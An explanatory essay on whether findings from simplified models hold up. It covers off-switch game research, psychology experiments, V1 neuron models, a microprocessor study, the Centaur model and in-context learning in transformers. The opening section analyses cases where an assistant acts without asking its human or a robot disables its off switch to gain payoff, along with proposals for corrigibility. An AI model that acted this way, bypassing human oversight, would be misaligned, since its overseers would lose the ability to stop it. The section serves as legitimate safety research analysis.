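Carey's robot has false beliefs, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gets a reversal with a robot whose beliefs are all correct and a human who is perfectly rational. The missing part it restores is the robot's private information. In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows what she wants. But the very capable AI systems that people worry most about switching off may well have seen a great deal that their users haven't.

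In the paper's main example, a person wants an AI assistant to help her delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal chance, and only she knows which. The assistant has code to delete the files, which is equally likely to be legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or do nothing. If the code runs, both receive the payoff below. Otherwise, both receive 0.

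| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user on version 1.0 faces an equal chance of +3 and −5, an average of −1, so she says no. A user on version 2.0 faces −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she says yes. The code runs in two of the four equally likely cases, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

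Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the user gives the same answers as before. The legacy code earns +3 or −1. The modern code earns 0 on version 1.0, where she stops it, and +5 on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best the pair can do. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

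When the assistant has legacy code, the user rejects it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Both answers are wrong, though sensible given what she knows. Running the legacy code without asking is worth +1 on average, while asking is worth −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The original proof assumed that a rational human always obtains max(U, 0), but she can do that only if she knows whether U is positive, and here the assistant has a fact she needs to work that out.

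An obvious remedy is to give the human more information. Garber and colleagues prove that, with both sides playing as well as possible, this never lowers the average payoff. But it can make the assistant ask less often. In a second version of the example there are three equally likely operating systems and two kinds of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
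| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She says yes on version 2.0 and no otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, she also says yes on version 1.1, because code B gains more there than code A loses. But her answers are then wrong for code A on both 1.0, where it works and she says no, and 1.1, where it fails and she says yes. The assistant does better to run code A without asking and ask only about code B, which raises the average payoff to 4/3 but means it consults the better-informed user half as often.

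Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant decides whether to attempt to fix all the bugs in a program, which helps novices but can harm experts, especially when there are few bugs. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it should ask when there are few or some and go ahead when there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it should ask only when there are few, so it defers in one case out of three instead of two.

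Letting the human and the assistant communicate doesn't reliably make the assistant defer more, either. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to her, and if she can tell it everything she has observed, it never needs to ask. When neither can share everything, Garber and colleagues prove that there are games where allowing the assistant a larger set of messages makes it defer less, and others where allowing the human a smaller set makes it defer less. More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, even when it makes the assistant defer less.

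It isn't obvious that any of this is bad for the human. In Carey's game she can lose 50 because the robot ignores her, but in the file-deletion game the assistant raises her average payoff from 1 to 7/4 by not asking. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so an assistant that maximises it may still act against her wishes. This is reasonable, but it goes beyond their model, in which the payoff is all that counts. The examples show that a well-meaning assistant won't always defer to a rational human, though Garber and colleagues say they don't know how often such situations arise in practice.

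### What is left of the theorem

Nobody has found a mistake in the original theorem. If the robot is trying to benefit the human, its beliefs about her preferences are correct, she knows whether the action is good for her, she chooses rationally and asking her has no downside, then in a single round the robot has no reason to avoid the off switch. Later work shows that this conclusion depends on several of these conditions, but it has also relaxed one. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can defer every time even if the human doesn't know everything relevant, as long as she knows at least as much as it does.

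Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the game as a simple stand-in for situations with many people, many machines and complex interactions over time. They listed complications they had left out, including a human who is unsure of the robot's plans, and said they intended to study repeated decisions and misspecified models. They also noted that pressing the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. In the holiday example, a robot that could disable the switch and then learn U on its own would get 5, compared with 4.1 if it deferred to an owner who is wrong 10% of the time. They still expected the main lesson, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, to generalise. Uncertainty remains useful in much of the later work, but a designer who relied on it alone could build a robot that ignores its off switch.

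Some recent critics question whether designers can meet the theorem's conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the robot must already be trying to maximise the human's utility, and nobody yet knows how to build such a system. It proposes a way of modifying any goal so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but neither prevents nor causes the press. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. The first reason applies to the comparison with free information, because such information helps only an agent that wants to use it.

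Another response is to reward deference directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi claims the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, including the version where both sides have private information. His agent's goal has five separate parts: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. The parts are in strict order of priority, so the agent can't trade a higher one for any amount of a lower one. An assistant like this would ask about the legacy code even though asking lowers the payoff in the table. People may want that from an off switch, but it departs from the original idea, in which a robot defers because deferring gets its owner what she wants.

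Most of these papers restore only one missing part. Carey's robot has the wrong formula but no private knowledge of the world. Garber and colleagues give their assistant private knowledge, but the payoffs are correct, the human is rational in most of their results, asking carries no penalty and there is only one round. Researchers have only recently begun to combine the restored parts, so how they behave together is mostly unknown. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that are each corrigible alone remain so as a group. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) combines parts of three earlier models. In CIRL, a robot must learn what the human wants. The off-switch game lets the robot defer, but only once. A later oversight game penalizes interaction but gives both sides full information. In the combined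 game, only the human knows her preferences, only the AI knows how good its proposals are likely to be, and each must decide when to involve the other.

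## Have simplified experiments misled psychology and neuroscience?

Psychologists have studied the mind through simplified experiments for over a century, so they have had longer than AI researchers to find out whether the results combine into an account of the whole. A laboratory experiment is a kind of toy model. The experimenter reduces a mental ability to one small task, such as deciding whether two letters match, and holds everything else fixed. Allen Newell, who helped found both AI and cognitive psychology, commented on a symposium of such experiments in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972, usually cited as 1973). He admired nearly all of them but doubted that they would add up to a theory of the mind, even after thirty more years and 300 more papers of the same quality.

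### Twenty questions

In a few minutes, Newell wrote down 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, each with its own series of follow-up experiments. He also listed 24 either-or questions behind much of the work, such as whether the mind searches its memory one item at a time or all at once, and whether there is one memory store or two. He compared this approach to the parlour game in which a player identifies an object by asking up to twenty yes-or-no questions. Twenty answers can pick out one possibility from over a million, but only if the answers stay settled. Newell thought that psychologists' questions instead became less clear over time, until everyone grew tired of them.

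Newell found an example in a new issue of *Science*. People who hear one series of items in the left ear and another in the right find it easier to report everything from one ear first than to alternate between ears. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent had attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears, and researchers had since written hundreds of papers on the subject. The new article proposed that memories fade at a steady rate, and that the order of reporting matters only because it changes how long each item must be remembered. Newell didn't judge whether this was right, but he was confident that it wouldn't settle the question.

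Newell blamed this partly on people's ability to do the same task in different ways. If a psychologist doesn't know which method a person used, someone can always explain the result by suggesting another. Averaging results from different methods is worse, and his rule was "Never average over methods". Suppose ten people each learn a word suddenly, the first on trial 1, the second on trial 2 and so on. Their average score rises by ten percentage points per trial. Nobody learned gradually, but a psychologist who saw only the average might invent a theory of slowly strengthening memories to explain it. One of the symposium papers had narrowly avoided this kind of mistake. David Klahr was measuring how long people take to say how many dots they see, and at one stage each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. When he looked at a single person and left out the trials with eye movements, the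 figure fell to 25 milliseconds.

Newell also thought that most theories lacked an essential component he called the control structure, which determines which mental operations a person carries out and in what order. Knowing the operations in a programming language isn't enough to predict what a program will do, because that depends on how the programmer combines them. Newell's main example was Atkinson and Shiffrin's well-known theory of memory, which described the memory stores precisely but needed a separate model for each task.

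He suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models, which are programs that perform the experimental task using a realistic control structure. They could choose one complex task, such as chess, and design all their small studies to fit into an account of it. Or they could keep their many small tasks but build one program that does them all, including reading the instructions.

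Donald Dansereau's work on mental arithmetic shows how the second remedy might be applied. He wanted to explain how people calculate products such as 17 × 638 in their heads, and wrote a simulation with half a dozen or more unknown quantities, such as the time it takes to move a number in or out of memory. He measured each quantity in its own small experiment and put the results into the larger model, rather than adjusting the quantities until the simulation matched people's times. This is the divide-and-combine strategy, but Dansereau had decided how the parts would fit together before he studied them.

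Newell spent much of his later career on the third remedy. According to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he developed SOAR, a general problem-solving program, presented it as a unified theory of cognition, and worked on it until he died in 1992.

His evidence was fairly thin. It consisted of a list he made in a few minutes and an article he happened to come across. He didn't count how many questions psychologists had settled, and he admitted to caricature. He also didn't want people to stop doing small experiments. He hoped the number of known phenomena would double in ten years, and worried only about how anyone would put them together.

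### Bars, gratings and photographs

Neuroscientists who study vision can measure how well their separate findings combine to explain a neuron's behavior. They record the electrical pulses of a single neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, while showing an animal a picture. They then build a model of the neuron and check how well it predicts the neuron's response to a new picture.

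Most of what researchers know about these neurons comes from very plain pictures, such as bars, spots of light and gratings (patterns of evenly spaced stripes). Many V1 neurons fire strongly for a bar at one angle and hardly at all for a bar at another. By about 1985, neuroscientists had settled on a model that treats such a neuron as a filter, a small template of positive and negative weights. The model multiplies the brightness of each point by the weight at that point and adds up the results. A picture that resembles the template gives a high total, and the neuron fires if the total passes a threshold.

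Some neurons, called complex cells, respond to stripes at the right angle wherever exactly the stripes fall. The model gives these neurons two filters, offset by a quarter of a stripe cycle. If φ is the position of the stripes within the cycle and A is the strength of the match, the two filters give A cos φ and A sin φ. Squaring and adding them gives

A² cos² φ + A² sin² φ = A²

which doesn't depend on φ. So the model neuron responds equally to the stripes in any position.

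These models predict responses to bars and gratings well and responses to checkerboards and random dots fairly well, but they do worse with natural scenes. In one ambitious attempt, researchers fitted such a model to the responses of V1 neurons to sequences of natural images, and it accounted for only a small fraction of the variation.

In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on his work with David Field, Olshausen argued that neuroscientists should admit how much they still didn't understand about V1, because doing so would allow for new theories. Olshausen and Field (2005) got the 85% by multiplying two fractions. They supposed that researchers had properly sampled about 40% of the neurons in V1, and that models explained 30 to 40% of the variation in those neurons' responses. The product is 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained. This figure is very rough, and it counts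 every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained, although existing models might fit some of them quite well.

Researchers disagreed about whether simple stimuli were adequate for studying vision. *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) argued for using natural stimuli, and noted that a growing number of researchers doubted whether simple ones were enough. In the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) replied that simple stimuli were still the most effective tools for studying the visual system.

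Rust and Movshon agreed that the 1985 model was missing parts, and listed five. Many neurons need more filters than the model gives them. They adjust their sensitivity depending on the brightness, contrast and timing of what is in view. They also adapt to recent contrast. Stimuli outside the patch of the scene that a neuron normally responds to can suppress its response. Over periods shorter than about 50 milliseconds, the timing of a neuron's pulses is less random than the model assumes. Researchers had discovered all five using artificial stimuli rather than natural ones.

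When a version of the 1985 model fails on photographs, Rust and Movshon saw no need to suppose that photographs reveal something new. The people testing it had left out parts they already knew about, and those omissions could explain the failure.

Rust and Movshon also thought that photographs make it hard to tell what a neuron is responding to, because features of natural scenes tend to occur together. For example, the edge of a table usually continues in a straight line, so a neuron that responds only to a short piece of the edge will also seem to respond to the next piece. With random dots or a carefully designed bar, the experimenter can show one piece without the other. They wanted researchers to build their models with artificial stimuli and test them on natural ones, except in higher visual areas, where so little is known that natural images may be the best or only way to start.

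Rust and Movshon acknowledged a weakness in their defence. Researchers had discovered the five missing parts largely in isolation, and nobody had a method for measuring all of them in a single neuron. Rust and Movshon wrote that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new model failed to capture. But nobody could have shown this, because nobody could yet fit the whole model to a neuron. By 2005, the divide-and-combine strategy had worked well for studying the parts of V1 responses separately, but researchers had barely begun to combine them.

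Later work gives each side some support. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization of Macaque V1 Neurons* reports that models that start from more complicated shapes predict V1 responses much better than models that start from the classical filters, especially in neurons that prefer complex patterns. This suggests that the problem was the simplicity of the filters themselves, not just missing components. On the other side, *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* describes a vision model that did well on a large database of natural images but got basic facts wrong about masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. The researchers found and fixed the fault with artificial stimuli, and the corrected model remained competitive on the database.

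Even a photograph simplifies the object it shows. In *The Treachery of Images*, Snow and Culham review evidence that people perceive, remember and attend to real objects differently from pictures of them. One likely reason is that people can physically interact with a real object, for example by picking up a cup.

### The brain of a video game

Neuroscientists can't check their methods against a known answer, the same problem The Transmitter raised about large neural networks. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, got around this by applying neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its 3,510 transistors (tiny switches) and their connections, which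 let them simulate it exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

They began with the equivalent of brain damage, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were needed for some games but not others. A neuroscientist applying the usual reasoning about neurons might mistakenly conclude that some of these transistors were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

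But no transistor is specialized for a single game. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then does something simple, such as adding two numbers. Its transistors form circuits for these steps, and every game uses the same circuits. A transistor could still look specialized if, for example, *Donkey Kong* had to carry a digit during an addition as it started up and the other two games didn't. Breaking a transistor in the carrying circuit would then stop only *Donkey Kong*. The experiment correctly shows that this game needs that transistor, but it reveals very little about what the transistor does, and the pattern probably wouldn't hold for a fourth game.

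The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched more often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, as a visual neuron might, but none of the ones Jonas and Kording examined was directly related to brightness. Different regions of the chip had their own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Most pairs of transistors seemed almost independent, but a model that treated them all as independent predicted very badly how larger groups behaved together. As with the medicines, someone looking at the parts two at a time would have missed this.

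Some of the findings were correct. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions detected that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, where results build up. When the chip ran the game *Pitfall*, however, the method missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method, which summarised the activity of all the transistors at once, picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Both are real and important, but they don't explain how the chip processes information. None of the methods came close to the explanation a student of electrical engineering could give.

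There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. A small team designs a chip, which has one kind of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time, whereas a brain evolved, has hundreds of kinds of neurons, and is noisy, massively parallel and able to reorganise itself after damage. Jonas and Kording mention most of these differences and say we should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, so we have little reason to expect a method that fails on it to work on a brain. This argument is persuasive about the chip's small size and complete lack of noise, but less so about its design. Engineers reuse the same adding circuit for everything, whereas neurons in different brain areas may be more specialised. If so, a neuroscientist could learn more from damaging one area than Jonas and Kording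 did from disabling a transistor.

Jonas and Kording also call their use of the methods naive. Neuroscientists usually start with a hypothesis and choose a task to test it, but Jonas and Kording only observed the chip as it started up three commercial games. They thought that disabling transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. The study is therefore awkward evidence against simplified experiments, because it shows that removing parts one at a time can mislead even with perfect data, but they suggested improving it by giving the chip a simpler task.

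### A map of possible experiments

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argued that little had changed in the fifty years since Newell's complaint. One of its examples is whether groups perform better than the same number of people working alone, which psychologists have studied for a century. Some find that groups do better because their members share information and correct one another's mistakes, and others find that groups do worse because their members slack off or quarrel. The experiments used different tasks, group sizes, rewards and time limits, and the researchers often didn't record why they chose them. As a result, nobody can tell whether two results that seem to conflict actually do, or whether they apply to different situations.

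Almaatouq and colleagues propose a method they call integrative experiment design. Researchers first list every feature on which experiments about a question could differ. Each possible experiment is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The researchers run experiments at many points, fit a model that predicts the results elsewhere, and test it on new points.

As with Tao's ten difficulties, the number of combinations grows quickly. A well-funded team could run all 256 experiments for 8 yes-or-no features, but 20 features give over a million, and the question about groups might need more than 50 features. So researchers have to sample, either by choosing experiments at random or by letting an algorithm pick whichever one is likely to be most informative.

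Two of the three earlier projects that come close to this design tested well-known kinds of finding. Psychologists had reported that a cue telling people to favour speed or accuracy affected them even when a second image hid it from awareness. Baribault and colleagues (2018) tested this in nearly 5,000 miniature versions of the experiment, randomly varying 16 details such as the colour of the cue. The cue had an effect only in versions where people could consciously see it. Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied people's choices between gambles in over 10,000 pairs. According to prospect theory, a famous account of risky choices, people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy winning it, and give small probabilities too much weight. Both tendencies varied with the gamble, and a model that allowed for this predicted people's choices better than prospect theory did.

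These are different kinds of failure. The report of unconscious influence was wrong about its main claim. Prospect theory was right about some gambles but overgeneralized to others, because people's attitudes interact with the choice they face.

The third project, the Moral Machine, asked people online whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It collected more than 40 million decisions, drawing on over 9 million possible dilemmas. Western philosophers have argued at length about whether causing harm is worse than allowing it, but people's preference for inaction affected their decisions less than most other features of the dilemmas did, and it was concentrated in Western countries.

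Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that an integrative study costing about $2 million could replace decades of separate papers costing tens of millions. They assume that a typical paper costs $100,000 in labour and only $1,000 in data, so collecting far more data is cheap by comparison. But they also assume that researchers know at the start which features to put on the map, and researchers learned this partly from those decades of separate papers. They accept that the map will miss some features, and suggest looking for experiments at the same point on it that give different results, since these must differ in some way the map doesn't show.

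The journal published commentaries alongside the proposal. Vandekerckhove's *Commensurability engineering is first and foremost a theoretical exercise* welcomes studies of this kind but argues that researchers need a theory before they can compare experiments. *Representative design*, by Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, denies that the proposal is the only realistic alternative to one experiment at a time. It favors the psychologist Egon Brunswik's approach, in which researchers sample situations from people's actual surroundings as carefully as they sample people. A random point on the proposal's map of possible experiments may describe a gamble that nobody would ever meet, and a model that is accurate across the whole map could still be poor at the few points that matter in daily life. *Replies to commentaries on beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2024) reports greater confidence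 in the proposal after the commentaries, and says that they raised important considerations about how people use it.

### One model for 160 experiments

Newell's third remedy was a single program that could do every task. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built something that looks like one. They wrote out the results of 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, covering more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then trained an existing large language model further on this collection and named the result Centaur. It can predict what a person will choose in any experiment that can be described in words.

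The Centaur model predicts human behavior well, including in some experiments unlike those it was trained on. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (2024), reports good results on six more kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. The psychologist Russ Poldrack told The New York Times (2025) that the model was the first to do all these types of task just as a human subject would.

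Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person, however. For example, someone might choose between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays out more often until halfway through, when the odds secretly reverse. She plays the first machine 55 times, notices the change, and plays the second 45 times. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of her last 99 choices right. But if the rule plays by itself, it never switches from the first machine, even after the odds reverse.

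Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur on a task like this, both at predicting choices and at playing alone. It predicted choices better than the language model it came from, but it was worse at switching machines when it played alone. In some runs it never switched. In a second task, also in its training data, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, and Centaur didn't reproduce this. In a third, a card-sorting test not in its training data, it made far more errors than people do, and a small model built for that test beat it at both predicting and playing. These are only three tasks, and in the slot-machine task the choices to predict came from a standard learning model instead of real people. But the failures involve the effects that psychologists designed these tasks to measure.

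Other critics have tested Centaur on different abilities. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of humans, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. According to SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI's Ability To Think Like Humans?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding argue that Centaur is poor at grasping the intent behind a question.

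Some critics argue that even perfect predictions wouldn't make Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanisms and could be trained equally well on data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that doesn't think could give the same answers as one that does, so matching people's answers can't show that Centaur works the way people do. Newell would probably have agreed with much of this. He wanted a single program because its control structure would be explicit, so anyone could check it against how people do each task. Centaur's control structure isn't explicit, because nobody wrote it and it can't simply be read off the network's parameters.

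Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a first step towards a unified theory, and give an example of how it could help psychologists find simpler theories. In the example, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. A language model suggested that people followed one of two rules, either counting the positive ratings or trusting the best expert. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this explanation didn't. Those choices suggested that people don't switch cleanly between the two rules, so the researchers used a weighted average of both instead. The new model predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did, and is simple enough for a person to understand.

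## Do findings from small neural networks hold in large language models?

AI researchers who work out how a small network operates still have to check whether a large language model, such as the one inside Centaur, works the same way. They have checked this for three well-known findings: how networks learn from examples in a prompt, which attention heads they use to do it, and how they store more information than they seem to have room for.

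### Does a language model train itself on its prompt?

A language model given "hot, cold; tall, short; wet," will usually continue with "dry". In 2022, two groups of researchers proposed that the network might do this kind of in-context learning by carrying out gradient descent, the step-by-step method developers use to train networks, on the examples as it processes them.

Both groups replaced language with linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight-line rule to data. In the simplest case, a hidden rule multiplies each input by a constant. The prompt shows that 1 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 6, and then asks about 4. Gradient descent can find the constant by starting with a guess of w = 0 and repeating this adjustment:

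new w = w + (η/N) × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)·xᵢ

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and output of each example, N is the number of examples, and η sets the size of the step. If η is 0.2, the first step moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, and the second moves it to 2.25. For an input of 4, the prediction is 6 after the first step and 9 after the second, and it gradually approaches the right answer, 12.

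A transformer can do this because of the form that the first prediction takes. For a new input x, it equals

(η/N) × Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x)

The calculation weights each example's output by how well the example's input matches the new input, then adds up the results. An attention head uses its relevance scores in almost the same way.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made one attention layer match one step of gradient descent exactly by leaving out softmax, the operation that converts an attention head's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. They worked out by hand the parameters that produce this match, then trained such a layer from scratch on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples. Training arrived at the same parameters, apart from a scaling factor. The layer's errors also matched those of gradient descent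 on inputs larger than any it had trained on. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that one step of gradient descent is the best that a single layer of this kind can do on such problems.

The match was less close in larger toy models. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step to describe these networks, and they had to tune ten additional numbers for a five-layer network. The agreement got worse when they put softmax back.

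*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) reports that the method a transformer used depended on its number of layers. The transformers were standard ones, with softmax and blocks of ordinary neurons. They were compared with textbook methods on problems that had too few examples to settle the answer, since this is where the methods disagree. A one-layer network came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match wasn't very close. Networks with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which fits the examples but penalises large constants. Those with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which directly computes the constant with the smallest squared error. For the two examples above, least squares gives 15/5 = 3, and ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 15/6 = 2.5. The claim that transformers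 learn by gradient descent was therefore true of only some transformers trained on regression, even before anyone tested it on a language model.

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", but they hypothesised that language models learn from prompts through similar mechanisms. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) examined what the toy models had left out, then tested this hypothesis on LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

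The most important difference was that the toy networks did not train on ordinary text. They trained only on lists of examples followed by a question, so they could reduce their error only by learning from examples. A language model trains on all kinds of text and develops the ability to learn from examples along the way. The hand-made parameters were also unrealistic, because in a model of LLaMA's size they would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in some attention matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer numbers close to zero.

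Shen and colleagues also pointed out that gradient descent on a whole batch of examples ignores their order. The sum above is the same whether 1 or 2 comes first. But language models often change their answers when someone shuffles the examples in the prompt. This doesn't rule out versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time, since those can also depend on order. When Shen and colleagues tried two such versions on ten orderings of eight examples, though, the language model was still considerably more sensitive to order.

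For their main test, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA one to eight examples in its prompt and recorded its answers. They then trained a fresh copy on the same examples by gradient descent and asked it the same questions without any examples in the prompt. If learning from the prompt were equivalent to learning by gradient descent, the answers should have matched. The researchers compared the two copies' accuracy, the overlap between their ten most likely next tokens, and the probabilities that each copy gave to the tokens on both lists. They found a clear gap on all three measures. The gap was about as large in LLaMA as in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

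The trained copies generally did worse, because a network that trains on a handful of examples tends to memorise them. They improved a good deal with 512 examples:

| Task | Accuracy after training on 8 examples | Accuracy after training on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic (AGNews) | 42% | 69% |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another (CB) | 39% | 72% |
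| The same kind of judgement, different data (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues report that training the model on 512 examples gave accuracy comparable to putting only a few examples in its prompt. They suggest that a language model may use the prompt examples to recognise a task it has already learned. A toy network can't do much of this, because each regression problem has a new random constant. If they are right, the toy model's most important omission was everything a language model learns before it receives the prompt.

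Shen and colleagues could not fully test the 2022 hypothesis, which was that the network contains a small hidden model and runs gradient descent on it. They trained the whole network and, separately, a single matrix in one middle or late layer, but the hidden model could be almost anywhere, and they couldn't search every possible subset of 7 billion parameters. Their results count against the strong claim that any pretrained language model learns any task from its prompt by gradient descent. They concede that this claim may be too strong to be a fair target, and describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

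The idea returned in 2025 in a form that does hold in real language models. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is the same as the effect of a particular change to the block's weights. Imagine that an attention layer outputs 5 with the prompt and 2 without it, and that the next layer multiplies this output by a weight of 4. With the prompt, the result is 20. Without the prompt, a weight of 10 would also give 20, so the prompt has the same effect as adding 6 to the weight. For whole lists of numbers, the change is

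ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where W is the original table of weights, and a′ and a are the attention layer's outputs with and without the prompt. In the example, this is 4 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 6.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the proof to any token and any block in the network. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) adapted the proof to the designs of current models and checked it on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. When they made the calculated changes to Gemma's weights and removed the prompt, it produced almost exactly the same probabilities as it did with the prompt.

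This claim transfers almost perfectly, but it is much weaker than the one from 2022. Some weight will always turn 2 into 20, whatever the network has learned, and Dherin and colleagues note that their result holds even for an untrained network. Goldwaser and colleagues had to run Gemma with the prompt before they could calculate the weight changes, and had to recalculate them for every new token. Dherin and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone can rewrite a series of weight changes as gradient descent on a suitably chosen measure of error. They recover the ordinary squared error exactly only for attention without softmax and with specially chosen weights, which is essentially the 2022 toy model again. They report that the implied changes follow those of real training quite closely, but this result comes from small transformers that learn linear functions.

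Researchers still use the regression problem but draw more modest conclusions from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses it to examine whether a transformer can infer an unknown rule from examples. It concludes that in-context learning is algorithmic, but that the training data shape the algorithm.

### Which attention heads learn from examples?

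Anthropic researchers looked for the parts of a network that carry out in-context learning. In networks with as few as two layers, they found attention heads that continue repeated patterns, which they called induction heads. If an article mentions "Quillon Street" and "Quillon" comes up again later, an induction head gives a high relevance score to the token that followed "Quillon" the first time, which makes the network more likely to predict "Street".

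*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning. When the researchers switched these heads off in small networks made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They called their evidence only suggestive for networks that also contain blocks of ordinary neurons, as language models do. In an attention-only network, the contributions of different heads essentially add up, so removing one head shows what it contributed. In networks with blocks of neurons, some in-context learning may come from interactions between the neurons and the attention layers, so removing a head no longer gives a clean measure of its importance.

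Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the importance of induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads, which other researchers had discovered more recently, carry a compact description of the task, such as "give the opposite". When researchers copy this description into a run where the examples are useless, the model often does the task anyway.

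Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for each role. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that a perfect pattern-copier would pick. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that "hot" might be paired with "short". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

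In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the rest, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But the scores were related. A typical top function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical top induction head ranked in about the same range on the function-vector score.

This relationship makes it easy to misread an ablation. Yin and Steinhardt switched off between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and tested it on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing the top induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, as the earlier work would predict. But removing the top 20% of heads by induction score also removes many of the best function-vector heads, which rank in the top 10% or so for induction. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction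 heads but kept the top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as from removing random heads. When they removed function-vector heads but kept the top induction heads, the models still got much worse at learning from examples.

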